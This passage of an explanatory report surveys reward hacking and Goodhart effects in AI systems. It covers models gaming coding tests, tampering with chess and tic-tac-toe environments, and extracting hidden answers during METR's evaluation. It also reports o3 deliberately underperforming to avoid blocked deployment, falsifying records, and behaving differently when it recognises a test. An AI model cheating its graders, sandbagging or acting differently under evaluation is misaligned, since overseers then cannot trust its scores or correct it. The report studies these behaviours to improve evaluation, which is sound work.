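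Karwowski and colleagues use this picture to decide when the optimiser should stop. Designers must supply an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the directions in which U and V rise fastest. The optimiser stops once U is rising, per unit of distance travelled, at less than sin θ times its unobstructed rate. In the greenhouse, the angle is about 37°, which has a sine of 0.6. Once the power runs out, U rises at 32% of its original rate, so the controller stops with V at 14.

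In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of the problem. The rule protects against every V within the angle θ, so it often stops while the real V is still rising. If V were heat alone, the rule would still stop the controller at six units instead of ten. Designers also have to know θ. They might estimate it from a sample of expert judgements, but if they set it too low, the outcome can be as bad as with no rule.

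### Language models trained on tests

Developers now train many language models by reinforcement learning on problems where a program can check the answer. For a coding problem, U might be whether the code passes a set of tests. Code can pass the tests without solving the problem, and this is easy to measure with a second, stricter check that plays no part in training. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) used a leaky evaluator to supply the reward and a strict one only to audit the results. The experiment trained four open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on 1,461 programming problems and kept another 163 for testing.

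*Countdown-Code* (2026) measures the true reward of several small models while they train on a flawed check. As the models learned to cheat, the true reward levelled off for two of them and fell for two others. The cheating carried over to LeetCode programming problems, which are harder and of a different kind. On these, three of the trained models cheated in 10–14% of the solutions that passed the visible tests.

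*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested released models in eight settings, five of which do not involve coding. In one, a customer-service agent decides which customers receive a link to rate the conversation, so it can withhold the link from angry ones. In another, a sales agent can meet its quota only by recording an invalid sale. Every leading model tested exploited its score at least some of the time in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least often. Newer models have since replaced all three.

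To test whether training was responsible, they compared four pairs of open models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by giving the first more reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The second model exploited its score more often in every pair, with relative increases of between 32% and 170%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. The training had consisted largely of mathematics and coding problems, so the effect seems to have spread beyond those tasks, though more weakly.

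Part of the increase may reflect ability rather than inclination, because some of the earlier models could not get far enough in the harder settings to cheat. Developers also changed more than one thing between the two models in a pair, so this comparison is less controlled than an experiment that varies only optimisation pressure. Giving a model more time to reason had a weaker effect. All six models tested this way cheated more at high effort than at low effort, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. Telling models not to exploit the score, or giving them a way to abandon the task, reduced cheating substantially but did not eliminate it.

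More capable models do not always cheat more. On *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for coding agents, Anthropic's reasoning models reward-hacked less as their coding ability rose, the opposite of what Pan and colleagues found in five of their nine tasks. A better programmer has less need to cheat because it can solve more of the problems. However, the benchmark's developers could not rule out that cheating had moved to harder problems. They also found that reward hacking was much more common on ambiguous problems.

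### Changing the game instead of winning it

In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues instructed language models to win against a chess engine. The engine was Stockfish, which plays far better than any person or any of the models (Schneier on Security, *More Research Showing AI Breaking the Rules*, 2025), so a model that played by the rules could expect to lose.

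The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek R1 often interfered with the chess game's environment without being prompted to. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only when the researchers told them that normal play would not work. An earlier forum post, *demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, summarises the same behaviour in o1-preview, an older OpenAI reasoning model. In a losing position, o1-preview wrote that its task was "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game".

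The instruction was to win, so a model could take it literally. This makes the experiment a fair test of a proxy, because designers often specify a result without saying which methods are acceptable. The experiment is weaker evidence about what models do when the rules are explicit or when they have a realistic chance of winning honestly.

*Winning at All Cost* (2025) tested models at tic-tac-toe against an opponent that plays perfectly, so the best honest result was a draw. The models that cheated usually changed the stored state of the game. Less often, they tried to change the program that applies the rules, and some tried to weaken the opponent. When the instruction was only to avoid losing, models frequently left the game, which satisfied the wording without any tampering. This shows that a small change in U can change the type of failure.

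### Whether reward hacking spreads to other misbehaviour

A model that learns to exploit one test might exploit others, and it might also become worse in ways unrelated to tests. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) looked for this wider effect and found that scores on tests of general misalignment rose clearly at about the time a model began to hack its reward. There was no such rise in training runs where the model never learned to hack.

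This alone does not prove that the hacking caused the change, because runs in which a model discovers a hack may differ from other runs in other ways. In a more informative second experiment, the researchers added instructions during training that presented the hacks as acceptable, a method known as inoculation prompting. These models still learned to hack, but their misalignment scores were close to those of models that never learned to. The wider misbehaviour therefore seems to depend on the context in which a model learns to cheat, not only on the cheating.

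The researchers also tried to produce this protection without the instructions by first training a model on invented documents stating that reward hacking is compatible with good behaviour. The model then consistently expressed this belief, even in a debate, but the belief did not protect it.

*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports a much smaller effect. Its model learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone and sometimes found new hacks in unfamiliar environments. Its behaviour hardly changed, except that it sought reward where this was fairly easy. Learning to hack one test therefore does not always make a model behave worse in general, and experimenters cannot yet predict when it will.

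### Which failures and assumptions the experiments test

The table sorts the experiments by the kind of failure they produced and by how much access the agent had to its own scoring. The last column gives the theoretical assumption that each experiment bears on most directly.

| Experiments | Main kind of failure | Access to scoring | Assumption tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold reward models | Regressional, then extremal | None | Errors are normal and independent of V |
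| Pan and colleagues | Extremal | None | Raising U eventually costs something V includes |
| Karwowski and colleagues | Extremal | None | Limits on what is possible force such trade-offs |
| Models trained on tests | Extremal or causal | Some, such as choosing who gives a rating | A high score requires good work |
| Chess and tic-tac-toe | Causal | Files that run and record the game | An agent can affect its score only by permitted moves |

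The first assumption fails in the gold-model experiments, because the gold score falls after its peak. Kwa and colleagues attribute such declines to errors that depend on V. The trade-offs in the next two rows appeared in five of Pan and colleagues' nine tasks and in about a fifth of Karwowski and colleagues' random problems, so they are not universal.

In Everitt and colleagues' terms, a model that alters the stored board is tampering with inputs, and one that rewrites the test for a win is tampering with the reward function. The customer-service agent that withholds the rating link is also tampering with inputs. The proofs about KL and chi-squared penalties exclude such actions.

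Whether any of these results are adversarial depends on the definition. In the board games, models clearly and actively manipulate their proxy, but a model can change the board to win without having any goal besides the one its designers set. The experiments on how misbehaviour spreads bear more directly on whether a model has another goal, but a worse score on a misalignment test does not identify one.

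The theory of embedded agents remains largely untested. The experimenters gave some agents access to their scoring, but no experimenter varied how accurately an agent could model the computer it ran on or the effects of its own forecasts.

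## Observations of AI systems under evaluation and in use

Observers can study the most capable AI systems on tasks that matter to people, but the causes and frequency of failures are hard to establish, partly because outsiders depend on developers for access. According to The Decoder, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, thinks outsiders looking for the root causes of an agent's misbehaviour would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar episodes. A more thorough investigation would involve retraining the model without parts of that data and checking whether the behaviour changed.

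### A score that depends on how evaluators count cheating

METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Its test suite has over 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, a new OpenAI model, and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software (METR, 2026).

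METR counts a run as cheating if the model improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or by using a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol put code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate of the model's ability depends heavily on how METR counts such runs.

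| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose, for example, that a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 20 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if METR discards those runs, and 80% if cheating counts as success. The model's 50% time horizon is therefore below 20 hours by the first method and above 20 hours by the other two.

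Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model, which might have solved some of the tasks honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the middle estimate is very uncertain. Even the standard method relies on METR detecting the cheating, because undetected cheating counts as success.

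METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The true objective is to learn how well the model can do long software tasks, and the proxy is whether its submissions pass. All three methods give the same answer for a model that never cheats, but for GPT-5.6 Sol the highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, because the model searched for any submission that would pass. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the result partly depends on the evaluators' choices.

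To judge whether GPT-5.6 Sol was dangerous, METR relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. It concluded that the model would not make fully automated AI research possible. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI reviewed its post before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

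### Coding benchmarks that reject correct answers

A score can also be wrong without any cheating. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems in which a model must repair or extend real software, and automatic tests check the result. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems, chosen because its o3 model did not consistently solve them in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in the tests or the problem description for 59.4% of the 138 problems.

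Some tests are too narrow and accept only one way of writing the solution. For example, one test imports a function called `get_annotation`, so a working solution that uses another name fails. Other tests check for fixes that the problem doesn't mention. One problem describes a single fault in a mathematics program, but its tests also check whether two others have been fixed. OpenAI found that models often fixed the described fault but failed the tests for the other two.

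These are measurement errors, since the tests would reject the same correct solutions even if nobody were trying to raise the score. The 138 problems are also an unrepresentative sample, because OpenAI selected problems that a model often failed. The audit was therefore suited to finding tests that reject correct solutions, but not tests that accept incorrect ones.

Optimisation can turn this kind of error into a Goodhart effect. The audit found about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the full set. A model that solved only the other problems would score 84%. To score higher, it would have to guess requirements missing from the description or remember the original solution from its training data. The faults hardly affected comparisons between models when they scored 30%, but near the top of the scale, a higher score may reflect guessing or memory more than skill. OpenAI also found that leading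 models could reproduce some of the original human-written repairs, which were in public code that many developers use for training.

OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. In July 2026, its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken too. OpenAI warns that such flaws can distort decisions about safety as well as research priorities, because developers use capability scores to decide what safeguards a model needs.

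### Models that notice a test

Even an accurate test can mislead if the model recognises it and behaves differently than it would in ordinary use. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI published an early measurement of this in September 2025. They studied an experimental training run that was part of o3's development, before any safety training, and tested the model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. During the run, the share of tests in which the model's written reasoning mentioned being in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%.

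The training tasks measured capabilities and did not include alignment tests. In a March 2026 follow-up, OpenAI reports that the model never mentioned alignment tests while taking capability tests. A broader habit of reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor its work, which OpenAI calls "metagaming", increased on both kinds of test. Longer reasoning does not explain the increase, because in one scenario metagaming became more common while reasoning length stayed about the same.

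Newer models can recognise tests well. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models transcripts of tests and of real use and asked which was which. It measured how often a model rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, where guessing would give 50%. The results ranged from 76% to 89%, and the newest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each did better than the same company's earlier models in the study.

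This comparison is more informative than the rate at which models correctly identify tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that a model recognised standard safety tests 98.9–100% of the time when asked whether it was in a test, but a model that always answered "test" would score 100%. The comparison still has a bias, because all the models tended to judge conversations written by Claude models as more like real use. It shows only that a model can recognise a test when asked. Li and colleagues did not measure how often models consider the question unprompted, or whether they act on the answer.

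Anthropic has used tools that read a model's internal states to try to measure how often its models treat a situation as a test and let that affect a substantive choice. By its count, this happened in 43% of automated behavioural audits for Claude Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) argues that Anthropic says little about how these choices changed, so readers cannot tell whether the audits make the model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

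Models from more than one company show this trend. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (thezvi) quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports similar recognition in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. According to *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* (Kumari), Anthropic accepts in its 2026 Risk Report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

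### What the model thinks the test is for

In November 2026, the OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared six models' behaviour in a safety test with their behaviour in similar situations from real use. The test measured whether a coding agent respects warnings. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the models wrote that somebody was testing them in 57.0–83.7% of test cases and 4.6–23.5% of real ones. All six nevertheless respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

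The models' guesses about the purpose of the test may explain this. When a model correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it inferred that the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in its material, it succeeded 22.8% of the time, presumably because it mistook the warning for one of those instructions.

The score therefore depends partly on the agent's model of its own situation. Suppose every attempt involved one of these two guesses, and that the guess caused the difference. If half the guesses were correct, the score would be about 42%. If a clearer hint raised the share of correct guesses to 80%, the score would be about 54%, although the model would respect real warnings no more than before. The study does not prove that the guesses caused the difference, and it matched tests to real cases only approximately.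 The test still had some value as a proxy, since OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use.

A model that recognises a test can also look better than it is. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a coding task designed to tempt models to cheat and added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary benchmark task with an exploitable flaw, so its low rates on obvious traps may not carry over to other work. peralice did the research in a couple of days and describes it as very tentative.

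One remedy is to make tests more like real use. OpenAI researchers took real conversations, removed identifying details, and had a new model write the next reply. According to The Decoder, when the frequency of a type of misbehaviour changed substantially between models, this method predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for standard tests. Standard tests also use unusually difficult questions, so the improvement may not come only from hiding the test from the model. For agents that use tools, the simulation has to invent the tools' responses, and OpenAI warns that inconsistencies in them can still reveal that the environment is artificial.

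Developers can also weaken their tests by responding to the results. If they keep changing a model until their monitors report less misbehaviour, they may get a model that misbehaves less or one that hides it better. In a scenario where o3 could falsify records, it did so in 95.2% of runs near the end of its capability training and in 0.7% after later training. Its written reasoning about graders and monitors fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. At the time of the follow-up, OpenAI could not tell whether the model now acted well for the intended reasons or had just stopped writing this reasoning down. For the same reason, METR says it might worry more about catastrophic misalignment if future models showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour.

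### How much the theory of embedded agents explains

GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating fits the theory in one respect, which is that the model could reach the hidden tests and answers and so could affect its score without doing the task. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the AI company Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the agents' main motive seemed to be understanding how their scorer worked.

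An agent can recognise a test without being embedded in its environment. Alexei, the video-game player, could behave differently once he worked out that a game was a practice round. Embeddedness matters more when the result of the test determines what happens to the model itself. In one scenario, researchers told o3 that scoring above a threshold would prevent its deployment. During capability training, o3 increasingly reasoned about being evaluated in this scenario. There was no such increase when a low score would prevent deployment. After its remaining training, o3 deliberately underperformed in 10.8% of runs, up from 1.7%. OpenAI thinks the consequences for deployment or for the model's capabilities were at least part of the reason. AIXI could not reason this way about changes to itself, because it treats its own policy as fixed.

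Flawed training may be enough to explain many of the other cases. When OpenAI trained GPT-4o on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the model became so flattering that the company withdrew an update. *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, a polemical forum post, blames the choice of training data. That explanation does not require the model to know anything about its own situation. Similarly, a coding model that learned to cheat on flawed training tasks may simply keep cheating when METR tests it.

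The o3 results support part of this explanation, since metagaming increased during training on ordinary capability tasks. But OpenAI observed very little successful reward hacking in that part of the training, so rewarded cheating is probably not the main reason the model learned to think about graders. Working out what a grader will check can also help a model produce an honest solution that passes. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by training otherwise identical models with flawed and repaired graders, then comparing how often each model reasons about its graders and exploits them. Outside evaluators cannot run this comparison if they can only query a finished model.
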